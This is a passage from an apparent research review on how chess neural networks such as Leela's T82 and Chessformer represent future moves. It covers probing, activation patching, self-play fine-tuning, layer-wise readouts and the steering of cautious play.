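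In one example, a queen sacrifice forces mate in three. The original value head rated the position after the sacrifice at 100% and the positions after the alternatives at no more than 62%, but the policy head ranked the sacrifice third. In five of the six illustrated positions, the value head already rated the winning move far above the others, so self-play only had to train the policy head to match the value head's ranking.

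These results suggest that copying visit counts had left many good moves ranked just below the top, and that a little practice without search could move them up. Practice did not recover moves to which the policy had given almost no probability. Even by the most favourable Elo figure, it closed only about a twentieth of the 337-point gap between Chessformer's policy head and the Stockfish oracle. Longer training might close more of the gap, but so far the two mismatches account for little of the strength a network loses by not searching.

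### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

As a control, Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of Chessformer on puzzles alone. It trained for the same 2,000 steps, on solutions to Lichess puzzles not used for testing. Its gain in puzzle accuracy was about three times the best gain from self-play, but it lost 730 of its 1,000 games against the original Chessformer.

They attribute this to the mismatch in positions. Every puzzle contains a winning move, while most positions in a game do not, so a network trained only on puzzles gets no training in quiet moves. The explanation is convincing, but the control differs from the self-play runs in its loss as well as its positions. Training on puzzles with a penalty for moving away from the original policy would show how much of the damage comes from the positions alone.

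The entropy bonus is a second example. Combined with adaptive randomness, it gave the best puzzle score of any self-play run but did not raise the rating. When Miłosz and colleagues raised its weight to 1, the network still solved 83.1% of the 10,000 ChessBench puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original network. That put it 576 Elo lower, at about 1800. Leela's old convolutional policy solves slightly fewer of the same puzzles but is rated close to 2100.

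Puzzle accuracy measures how often a network finds a winning tactic when there is one. Calculating it takes little compute, and Miłosz and colleagues used it to choose the strength of each penalty. But it can rise while playing strength falls, so a gain in puzzle accuracy after further training is evidence of a stronger player only if results in games also improve.

### A student of Stockfish might respond differently

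Chessformer learned from MCTS, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a network trained on Stockfish's labels. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) used the largest ChessBench network's win percentages as rewards in reinforcement learning to train language models to choose moves, but kept the network itself fixed.

The method may not carry over easily to ChessBench's networks. The forward penalty is useful only if the original policy spreads its probability over several good moves, as a policy trained on visit counts does. ChessBench's cloned networks learned from a single best move per position, and Miłosz and colleagues expect an original policy of that kind to pull the new policy towards one move. The action-value networks have no policy head, so self-play would have to correct their win percentages directly.

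These networks might also have more to gain from self-play. Their labels don't penalize aimless moves in a won position, but in self-play such moves can lead to a draw, and that result would lower the values of those moves. Repetitions would remain a problem, because the networks' input doesn't show them.

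## Evidence of look-ahead inside the networks

Look-ahead means using information about specific future moves to choose the present one. A network's choice of move can't show whether it did this, so researchers have looked for evidence in the numbers inside the networks.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Leela's networks, which learned from Monte Carlo tree search. Two studies have looked inside the largest ChessBench network, but neither tested whether it represents future moves.

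### Studies of the ChessBench networks

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the 270-million-weight network. A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect one fact from a network's internal numbers while the network stays fixed. These probes were for six strategic concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, which experts had labelled in test positions. In the early layers, simple probes identified the concepts with 70% to 85% accuracy, but by layer 15 this had fallen to between 50% and 65%. Accuracy also fell when probes trained on ordinary chess were applied to Fischer random positions. For knight outposts, it dropped from 83.6% to 72.4% with the best method.

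Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift away from human concepts. A simpler possible explanation is that the last layers only have to produce a win percentage for one move, so a concept no longer needs to be readable once it has influenced that estimate.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* tested whether a network represents a more concrete fact, that a piece is pinned to its king. A probe could detect pins much better from the network's internal numbers than from the raw board or an untrained network. Shifting these numbers along the direction associated with pins changed the network's predicted win percentages, but rarely the move it recommended. Shifting them along a control direction, associated with the broader fact that a king and a long-range piece stand in line, had an even larger effect, although the two directions were almost unrelated.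 A change in output after such a shift is therefore not enough to show that the concept the direction was named after is responsible.

### Choosing positions that need calculation

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied T82, the Leela network that Ruoss and colleagues had also tested. They used its policy head without search. They first trained the network slightly further so that it no longer relied on earlier positions, which would have been awkward to alter in the experiments.

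The numbering includes both players' moves. The first move is the one the network has to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move, two plies after the first.

Many Lichess puzzles have a familiar pattern that gives the solution away. To remove these, Jenner and colleagues used Little Demon 2, a Leela network with only 390,000 weights. They started with 900,000 puzzles whose solutions are at least three plies long and applied three filters:

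- Little Demon 2 had to give each of the player's correct moves a probability of 10% or less.
- T82 had to give each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 had to give the opponent's expected reply at least 50%, so that there was only one likely line to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. Keeping only puzzles that T82 solves is practical because a network that fails a puzzle may be following any of many wrong lines, and nobody knows which one to look for inside it. But this also excludes cases like those Sandmann and colleagues found, where a Leela network favours the winning move in its middle layers but not in its final output.

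The filters also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of those that remained, up from 47% in the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there.

### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching tests whether a particular part of a network affects its output. Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output. In T82, each square has 768 of them after every layer. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing one square's activations after one layer with those from the altered board, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the correct move became less likely, the replaced activations had contained information the network needed.

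The alteration has to ruin the solution without being obvious. For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred changes, each adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those that cut T82's probability for the correct move to below 10% but barely lowered that of the small network, Little Demon 2. It then chose the one that affected Little Demon 2's output least. The experiment therefore focuses on whatever allows T82 to solve puzzles that the small network can't.

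In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn must capture it, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The altered board differs only on h6, which lies between h4 and Black's king. The change was presumably an added pawn, which would block the rook's check and leave White a knight down.

In an early layer, patching h6 has the largest effect because little information about the change has reached the other squares yet. In a middle layer, the most important square is h4, where the rook will land two plies later. Since h4 has the same contents on both boards, the difference must have reached it from h6. In a late layer, the most important square is g6, which the policy head uses to score the knight move.

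The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect as a fall in the correct move's log odds,

log odds = log [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. This is enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%, or 90% down to 58%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. The average of these was only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. This is a demanding comparison, because it uses the most important of 61 squares rather than a typical one.

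Jenner and colleagues found the same pattern in the value head, which shares T82's main layers with the policy head.

The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it lands on a different square from the other moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much processing, or that losing track of the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

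This experiment shows that T82 depends on the information stored on the third move's square, but not what that information is. The numbers on h4 might represent a rook arriving there with checkmate, or they might only mark h4 as a good square for an attack along that file.

### An attention head that links the two moves

Between the middle and late layers, the important information moves from the third move's square to the first move's. To find out how, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of T82's 360 attention heads in turn. Patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

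Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that brings information from the third move's square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set this weight to zero, the correct move's log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had far less effect. In most puzzles, though, the drop from removing the one weight was smaller than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

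Jenner and colleagues also found attention heads that follow the way a piece moves. By inspecting examples, they identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move brings a rook to h4, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. They tested this on puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move. In the heads for the piece that makes that move, they blocked the flow of information out of the move's target square, except to the square the piece came from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or for a random square, had little effect.

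That control makes general damage to the network an unlikely explanation for this result. The result suggests that the network processes a piece as if it were already on a square it hasn't reached yet.

Most of these effects were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the result for L12H12 was reversed, and zeroing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than cutting the link. The link may therefore serve mainly to handle sacrifices, which are unusually common in the filtered puzzles.

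### Reading the third move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It receives the activations for the whole board and the target square of the first move. It then gives every square *y* a score,

score(*y*) = (*U***h**_*y*) · (*V***h**_*t*)

where **h**_*y* is the list of activations for square *y* and **h**_*t* is the list for the first move's target. The matrices *U* and *V*, which the probe learns, each reduce a list of 768 numbers to 32. Softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. This is the same calculation that an attention head uses to compare two squares, and Jenner and colleagues chose it because of what they had seen in L12H12.

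They trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. After layer 12, it identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of T82 with random weights. A random guess among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time, so the board layout alone provides some information, but most of the probe's success depends on what T82 learned in training.

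A trained network that can't solve these puzzles, such as Little Demon 2, would be a stricter control. It would show how much of the 92% comes from ordinary chess knowledge, like which squares are useful for attacking a king. The figure also applies only to puzzles that have one likely line and that T82 had solved.

The probe identifies the move but can't show that the network uses this information. Patching does show use, although it doesn't identify the move. Together they are good evidence that the network looks ahead along a single line in difficult tactical positions, though a network might also learn some three-move combinations as patterns. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that T82 looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares several lines, which they regard as part of search.

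"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" suggests that the ChessBench network may also have learned to look ahead, because it is similar to T82 in design and strength. This is plausible, but the same experiment might miss it. The experiment looks for future moves on the squares where they end because T82's policy head scores a move from the activations on its start and end squares. The ChessBench network has a separate token for the move, so its design does not similarly encourage it to store a future move on the square where that move ends.

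### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments on T82 to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth, six plies after the move the network has to choose.

The importance of a future move depended heavily on where the earlier moves landed. Cruz gave each puzzle a code with one digit per move, using the same digit for moves that land on the same square.

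| Code | What happens | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures twice in a row, then the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | The opponent captures once, then every move lands on a new square | Moderate |
| 11233 | The player's fifth move lands where the opponent has just moved | Very weak |

Cruz found the same order for the third move. Its square matters most when the opponent has just captured on the square of the first move, and least when the third move lands where the opponent has just moved. The head L12H12 also follows this pattern at different distances, and in some puzzles it moves information from the fifth move's square directly to the first move's square. Cruz concludes that the network applies similar mechanisms to near and distant moves. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, and another head in the same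 layer, L12H17, matters more in long lines that don't.

Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead. For the seventh move, they did only slightly better than on a network with random weights, and patching that move's square had a small effect. Cruz therefore puts the seventh move near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The probes also predicted the opponent's moves well, although patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect.

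The evidence for the longest lines is thin. Cruz had about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, split among many codes, and studied some codes with only about 50 examples. The rule about landing squares came from the same results it describes, and some codes, such as 12334, don't fit it. New puzzles would test the rule better.

A seven-move limit is also hard to relate to playing strength. Chessformer, a larger and newer Leela network than T82, solves 58% of mates in five, where checkmate comes on the ninth move, counting both players' moves. It may look further ahead, or it may often find the right first move without representing the whole line.

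Cruz also tested whether T82 considers more than one line. The test used puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each was followed by a clear expected reply and third move. The two first moves and the two third moves also had to land on four different squares. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these and a few other conditions.

When the network was undecided between moves A and B, patching the target square of B's third move often made A more likely, and patching that of A's third move often made B more likely. When both lines started with a capture on the first move's square, the attention head L12H12 seemed to carry information back within each line separately. The network therefore has information about the continuations of both moves at once.

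This result is the closest these experiments come to showing a comparison between lines, but it could arise without one. The network could score A and B independently, each with its own short look-ahead. Because softmax makes the probabilities of all the moves add up to 100%, anything that lowers B's score makes A more likely. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

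### Breaking the network into readable parts

Jenner and colleagues, like Cruz, had to decide in advance which squares and heads might matter. Lin and colleagues instead broke down every layer of Leela's Chessformer and looked for the parts that affected a given move.

A single number inside a network usually contributes to many unrelated computations, so it rarely has a clear meaning. Lin and colleagues trained replacement layers that approximate the output of the originals using a large set of "features", of which only a few are active on any one square. For the small networks that process each square's token separately, the replacement computes

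*z* = TopK(*W***x** + *b*), output ≈ *W*′*z* + *b*′

where **x** is the layer's input and *z* gives the strength of each feature. TopK keeps the *K* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The replacement for attention works on the same principle and also records which squares each feature drew on. The training data contained 800 million tokens, each for one square of a position.

To find out what a feature represents, Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where it was most active and tested their interpretation with a fixed rule. One feature, for example, marks squares that the player's knight can reach. It was active only on such squares, and on 61% of them. A feature interpreted as marking an opposing queen that threatens mate fit its rule less well, with corresponding figures of 67% and 10%. Three chess players rated how consistently units responded, on a scale from 1 to 5. The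 features scored 4.15 for the token networks and 3.73 for attention, while the original network's units scored 2.05.

Lin and colleagues then removed features one at a time to see which changed the probability of a particular move. They call the most influential features, and the connections between them, the move's reasoning pathway.

In the position where White's queen can mate by capturing on h7, the mate works because a bishop on d3 protects the queen. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues blocked this connection in all three, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution instead reduced it to 0.7%. Another feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its rank. Copying it onto h7, so that the network processed the pawn there as defended,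 reduced the probability to 9.3%.

These interventions show that the network uses relevant facts about attack and defence. But those facts describe the current position, and the line is only one ply long, so this example provides little evidence about look-ahead. Lin and colleagues report that in another position, the pathway reproduces the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found and shows a more complete chain of steps.

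More broadly, they found that different candidate moves have mostly separate pathways. In each position, they took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two most likely moves, then divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. The last column gives the approximate number of shared features, calculated from this ratio.

| Positions | Overlap (%) | Shared features out of 100 |
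|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05 | 13 |
| One move clearly preferred | 1.63 | 3 |
| Network undecided | 8.39 | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7 | 24 |
| Features chosen at random | 0.17 | Fewer than 1 |

The pathways also have little effect on each other. In positions where the network clearly prefers one move, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but features in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%.

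Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning. Some parallelism is inevitable because the network must score every legal move in a single pass. The separation between the pathways is more informative, because it suggests that the network builds support for each move largely independently. Alpha-beta search, by contrast, uses the value of one move to decide how much work to do on the next.

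The influential features also concentrate on a move's start and end squares in the later layers, until nearly all the effect comes from those two. This partly reflects the design of the policy head. Jenner and colleagues saw the same shift towards the first move's square in T82.

The method can't show that every pathway contains future moves, or that the network weighs one line of play against another. It would count a pathway made up of facts about the current board in the same way. The replacement layers also only approximate the real ones, and Lin and colleagues could not interpret all the features.

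### Skill and depth in Maia-3

Researchers can also study what the layers do by changing how well a network plays without changing its weights. This is possible with Maia-3, a Chessformer that predicts human moves, because its input includes a player's rating. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100 and measured which attention heads mattered at each step.

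The version of Maia-3 in the main experiments has 23 million weights and eight layers with 16 heads each. Litman removed the output of each head in turn and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. Averaging the layer numbers, weighted by the size of these changes, gives a centre of mass:

centre = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

Suppose the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 a total effect of 1. The centre is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4, or 3. If the effect in layer 6 grows to 3, the centre moves to 4, even though layer 2 contributes as much as before.

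Litman started with forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. Each kind of forking piece had 500 positions, and the main results come from those where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating. From the lowest rating to the highest, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and between 0.52 and 0.55 layers deeper for pawn, bishop and rook forks. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps between ratings for all four pieces.

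One attention head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest ratings, where they accounted for 30% of the total effect. At least one of them seems to connect valuable pieces with squares from which a knight could fork them.

Litman's other results count against the idea that deeper computation at higher skill means the network looks further ahead. Quiet moves also shifted deeper, and so did blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though blunders became less likely as the rating rose. To isolate the shift specific to tactics, Litman subtracted the shift for the best other move in the same position.

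| Type of puzzle | Extra shift (layers) |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.51 |
| Mate in one | 0.15 |
| Mate in two | 0.10 |
| Mate in three | 0.12 |
| Sacrifice | 0.01 |

The three figures for mates differ by no more than their margins of error, although longer mates should have a larger shift if the shift measured look-ahead. Sacrifices, which gave the strongest signs of look-ahead in T82, had no clear extra shift. Maia-3's rating setting therefore seems to bring in later heads for specialised work, such as recognising knight forks, without a measurable link to the number of moves ahead.

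The rating setting may change how a network uses its knowledge more than what it represents. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2 on positions where it blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network with an average accuracy of about 96%, which hardly changed with the rating. Retraining only the final layer, which turns the internal numbers into move scores, raised the network's accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. At low ratings, Maia-2 had often represented the relevant threat and blundered anyway, so reading a future move from a network with a probe isn't enough to show that the move affects its choice.

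## Does look-ahead decide the move?

Information about a future move can influence a network's choice without deciding it, and the network may have that information without having calculated anything. The LessWrong author p.b. doubts that Leela's network calculates ahead. Sandmann and colleagues accept that it does, but found thousands of puzzles in which it still plays a different move.

### The case for pattern recognition

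In the puzzle from the patching experiments, White sacrifices a knight on g6 so that a rook can give mate on h4. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024) argued that networks learn such combinations as patterns that span several moves. A network might first learn that the knight move is often good when Black's king is on h8, White controls g8 and a white rook can reach the h-file. More examples would teach it the exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a network would need information about h4, so patching that square would make the knight move less likely, as Jenner and colleagues found.

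The two explanations predict different moves when a position has a new detail. A general procedure would make the moves, reach the position with the rook on h4 and find the bishop's block, even if no training example had contained such a block. A network that had only learned the pattern would still sacrifice the knight.

Jenner replied that these are the ends of a continuous range. A network could learn the combination for these exact squares, then for the mirror image, and then more generally that the h7 pawn can't safely capture anything on g6. Each step makes the pattern more like a procedure. Jenner put Leela's network somewhere in the middle, and noted that it uses the same attention heads in many kinds of position. But Jenner thought that most of the network's weights store knowledge and patterns, and that look-ahead may account for only a small part of its strength. Jenner and p.b.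 therefore disagree less than the titles of their work suggest, especially since p.b. was arguing against search through many possible outcomes, and Jenner and colleagues claimed only look-ahead along one line.

p.b. also ran a test, using chess compositions. Composers design these problems to be surprising, so they differ from positions in real games. Out of 193,704 problems, 1,895 passed the filters and had exactly one winning move, and 1,274 of those were forced mates in fewer than ten moves. The network found the first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895. If it had calculated the mates, p.b. reasoned, it should have found longer ones harder, and its value head should have been confident of winning. In fact it solved longer mates more often. The value head's average chance of winning was about 40% for mates the network solved and 30% for those it missed, whatever their length.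 When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to almost zero even in problems the network solved.

The result for length is weak evidence because, as p.b. acknowledges, short compositions probably have more surprising first moves. The newer Chessformer did worse on longer mates in ordinary Lichess positions, but that doesn't prove that it calculates either.

The low win estimates are hard to interpret too. The value head learned from the results of self-play games, so its estimate for a position should depend on which moves the policy is likely to play:

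win chance now ≈ Σ π(*a*) · (win chance after *a*)

where π(*a*) is the policy's probability for move *a*. Sandmann and colleagues checked this on one set of hard puzzles, and the two sides averaged 21.6% and 23.0%. Now suppose that the policy gives a mating move 40%, more than any other, and that the value head gives White a 95% chance after it and 5% after the alternatives. The estimate for the position is then 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 5, or 41%. An estimate of about 40% is therefore compatible with a network that has found the mate and rates it as almost certainly winning.

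Jenner objected that the compositions are too hard. The network may get many first moves right because they look natural, without any information about why they win. Jenner and colleagues had used a much weaker network to filter out such cases. Jenner predicted that the weak network would often assign a fair probability to the right first move in a composition, that patching would have smaller effects there, and that Leela's network would often go wrong later in the solution. p.b. had considered the same kind of filter but expected critics to say that it selects puzzles that networks are bad at.

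### Unfamiliar positions and longer lines

A network's tactics should still work in positions unlike its training data if it looks ahead with a general procedure, but should fail if it relies on patterns that those positions lack.

The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained on ChessBench gives mixed evidence of look-ahead. In strange positions it was better at following the rules than at choosing good moves, as one would expect if its knowledge of how pieces move were more general than its knowledge of what to play. But it did almost as well on puzzles with kinds of material missing from its training as on ordinary puzzles. The researchers describe its adaptation to chess variants as partial and contrast it with the explicit reasoning of search programs. They measured only its moves, though, not the computation that produced them.

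In the discussion with Jenner, p.b. proposed a sharper thought experiment. One network is trained to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, with one tactical motif removed from the mate data but left in the move data. A network that looks ahead could still report the mate by following its own predicted moves to the end, whereas one that relies on patterns would never have connected the motif with mate. While p.b. expected almost total failure, Jenner expected the network to succeed if the motif was narrow and was unsure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. The result would also depend on how much computation the two outputs share.

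The two views also differ about longer lines. A network that follows a procedure should reuse the same parts for each further move until it runs out of layers. One that relies on patterns should become less reliable with each extra move, because there are more possible combinations and it has seen fewer examples of each.

The experiments on T82, the Leela network in both look-ahead studies, give some support to each view. The attention head L12H12 carries information back from both near and distant moves, which looks like reuse. But Cruz found that different kinds of puzzle depend on different heads. When the first three moves all land on one square, two heads in layer 11 matter most. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, no single head has a strong effect in three-move puzzles. One general procedure wouldn't need separate parts for these cases, so T82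 more likely has a collection of specialised mechanisms, some of which work at several distances. This is close to the middle position Jenner described.

### Reading a move from each layer

In the November 2026 version of their study, Sandmann and colleagues examined what T82 would play if its computation stopped early. The network has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and each layer adds its results to a running total for every square. Normally only the total after the last layer goes to the policy head, but researchers can send the total from an earlier layer instead and read off move probabilities. This technique, called the logit lens, comes from work on language models.

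T82 needs an extra step because it rescales the total after each addition. Sandmann and colleagues still run the later layers, but they zero out whatever those layers would add and keep their rescaling factors. The numbers then reach the policy head on roughly the scale it normally receives, with no new information from the later layers.

They had the readouts play a tournament against each other and also ran them as bots on Lichess.

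| Readout | Tournament Elo | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 545 |
| Layer 2 | 730 | 655 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 | 906 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1482 |
| Full network | 2268 | 2099 |

Layers 6 to 11 add only 124 Elo in the tournament, while layers 12 to 14 add 1,151, more than half of it in the final layer. Attention head L12H12 is in layer 12, but that layer has 23 other heads, so the gain can't be credited to look-ahead alone.

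The inner layers differ from the full network in more than strength. In 10,000 positions from computer games, their rankings of the legal moves had little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12. In the earliest layers, the correlation with the final ranking was slightly negative.

### Solutions that the output drops

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move is the top choice at some inner layer but not in the final output. They searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles with filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, and left out mates in one. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%, so that it would probably complete the win if the first move were made for it. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Similar filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

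In one forgotten puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a rook on g4. The table gives the probability of this move and of two quieter rook moves.

| Readout | Sacrifice on g4 (%) | Check on f1 (%) | Rook to h1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 71.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Layer 10 | 88.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Layer 12 | 86.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Layer 13 | 61.0 | 16.9 | 5.0 |
| Full network | 12.1 | 40.4 | 23.0 |

According to Stockfish, the sacrifice leaves Black about six pawns ahead, while the other two moves lead to a level game. T82's own value head gives Black a 97.9% chance of winning after the sacrifice and a 73.6% chance of losing after the check that the network plays.

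This is typical. When the value head compares the positions that different moves lead to, it prefers the one after the solution in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. The two heads evaluate different boards, so they don't contradict each other. Once the sacrifice has been played, the network has one ply less to work out. The value head's average estimate of the chance of winning rises from 21.6% at the puzzle position to 75.6% after the correct move.

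The value head's estimate before the first move averaged 63.0% in the puzzles that T82 solved. This was 41 points higher than in the forgotten puzzles, whereas p.b. found a difference of only about ten points between solved and unsolved compositions. The larger gap supports Jenner's view that the compositions were an unsuitable test. The support is limited because the value head's estimate partly reflects how likely the policy is to play the winning move.

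### Is the look-ahead still there?

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the output drops these solutions because look-ahead has failed. They repeated the earlier patching, ablation and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Probes identified the third move's target square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Patching that square also lowered the correct move's log odds. By their criterion, which compares this effect with that of patching random squares, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles they tested.

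In one puzzle, cutting the link in L12H12 that brings information from the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the correct move's probability in the final output from 5.8% to 1.0%.

The fall from 5.8% to 1.0% suggests that the look-ahead information raises the probability of the correct move, but that other information outweighs it. This description is milder than Sandmann and colleagues' statement that the network computes the solution "but does not use it". It fits the median forgotten puzzle, where the correct move still gets a probability of 15.9%. It also fits the finding that self-play without search mostly corrects mistakes where the right move was already ranked second.

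It is less clear how often the inner layers depend on look-ahead to find the solution. In 2,068 of the forgotten puzzles, the network showed look-ahead and ranked the correct move first at layer 13. Cutting the link in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting all the other links in that head did so in 9.8%. Cutting a similar link in layer 13 as well raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. Sandmann and colleagues treat these percentages as lower limits because the information can travel by other routes. But in some of the remaining puzzles, the inner layers may have ranked the move first simply because it was a promising capture or check.

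### A preference for cautious play

Sandmann and colleagues propose that "safety priors" in the late layers override the solution. These priors favor cautious chess, such as protecting the king, keeping material and avoiding sacrifices. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead.

To measure caution, they used Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function, which has separate scores for threats, king safety and so on. For each score *c* and each layer, they calculated

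preference = Σ π(*a*) · Δ*c*(*a*)

where π(*a*) is the probability that the layer's readout gives to move *a*, and Δ*c*(*a*) is how much the move changes the score. Suppose an attacking move raises the score for the player's own threats by 80 and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives them 75% and 25% has a preference of 62.5 for threats, and one that gives them 25% and 75% has a preference of 27.5. In positions from ordinary games, the last few layers of T82 shift towards protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and away from attack.

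This shift could accompany the errors without causing them, so Sandmann and colleagues intervened. For each score and layer, they worked out which small change to a square's 768 activations would most increase the full network's preference for that score, averaged over 10,000 game positions. They then added a multiple of this change on every square:

**h**′ = **h** + α · *m* · **v**

Here **h** is the list of activations for a square, **v** is the direction of the change, *m* is the usual size of the activations in that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α steers the network against the preference.

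The best setting, applied at layer 13 with α = −0.5, steered the network away from reducing the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which had been used to choose the setting. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, raising the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

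Steering at layer 2 also helped. In 240 forgotten puzzles that it recovered, the correct move's probability hardly changed in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. The early change therefore seems to have weakened the late shift to caution that overrides the solution, rather than helped the network find it.

But the best setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These puzzles had no dropped solution to restore, so steering must do more than remove an override. It may make all captures and checks more likely, which would help because the winning move in a puzzle is usually forcing. Sandmann and colleagues found some support for this, as scores that better distinguish captures, checks and sacrifices from other moves tend to recover more puzzles (a correlation of 0.45). However, three of the four safety-related scores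 work better than this relationship predicts, so a general bias towards forcing moves probably explains only part of the effect.

The steering tests also used only puzzles. Chessformer became much weaker in games when Miłosz and colleagues trained it on puzzles alone, and a less cautious T82 might also get weaker in games. The 71.7% is good evidence that caution suppresses these solutions, but not that the network would play better overall without that caution.

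Lin and colleagues used a different method and found something similar in BT4, another Leela network. BT4 underrated a mate in one because it gave too much weight to a pawn's defensive role.

### What the training target would have been

The policy head learned to match visit counts from a search, so its preference for quiet moves in these puzzles could have come from that search. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on each puzzle with the settings that had produced T82's training data. In the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of those puzzles.

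The teacher would therefore have played these sacrifices. The positions most likely never occurred in training, and the network seems to have applied a caution that is usually right in the positions it did train on. Its failures on the forgotten puzzles are thus errors of generalisation, which rules out the objection that it was doing what it was trained to do.

The final layer fixes more of these hard puzzles than it spoils, and it also makes the network about 600 Elo stronger in games. Layer 13 ranked the correct move first in only 76.7% of the solved puzzles, so the final layer gained about 5,500 solutions. It lost about 3,780, because layer 13 also ranked the correct move first in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In the rest of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move had already lost its lead before the final layer. Comparing the training loss is less informative. By that measure, layer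 13 was closer to the target than the full network in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles and only 7.3% of solved ones, but a difference is unavoidable because the two groups were chosen by whether the final output was right.

### Could the readout be misleading?

The policy head was trained only on the output of the last layer, so if an inner layer marks a capture as worth examining, the policy head might turn that mark into a high probability of playing it. This seems to happen in a puzzle that T82 solves with a knight sacrifice, where the earlier favourites look more like candidates than decisions. At layer 9, the readout gives 49% to a queen check that loses the queen for nothing. At layer 12, it gives 52% to a rook move. The final output gives 88% to the knight sacrifice.

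The definition of a forgotten puzzle makes this problem worse, because the solution has to rank first in only one of the 15 readouts before the final one, counting the input. In some forgotten puzzles, a forcing move probably ranked first briefly for reasons that had little to do with the winning line.

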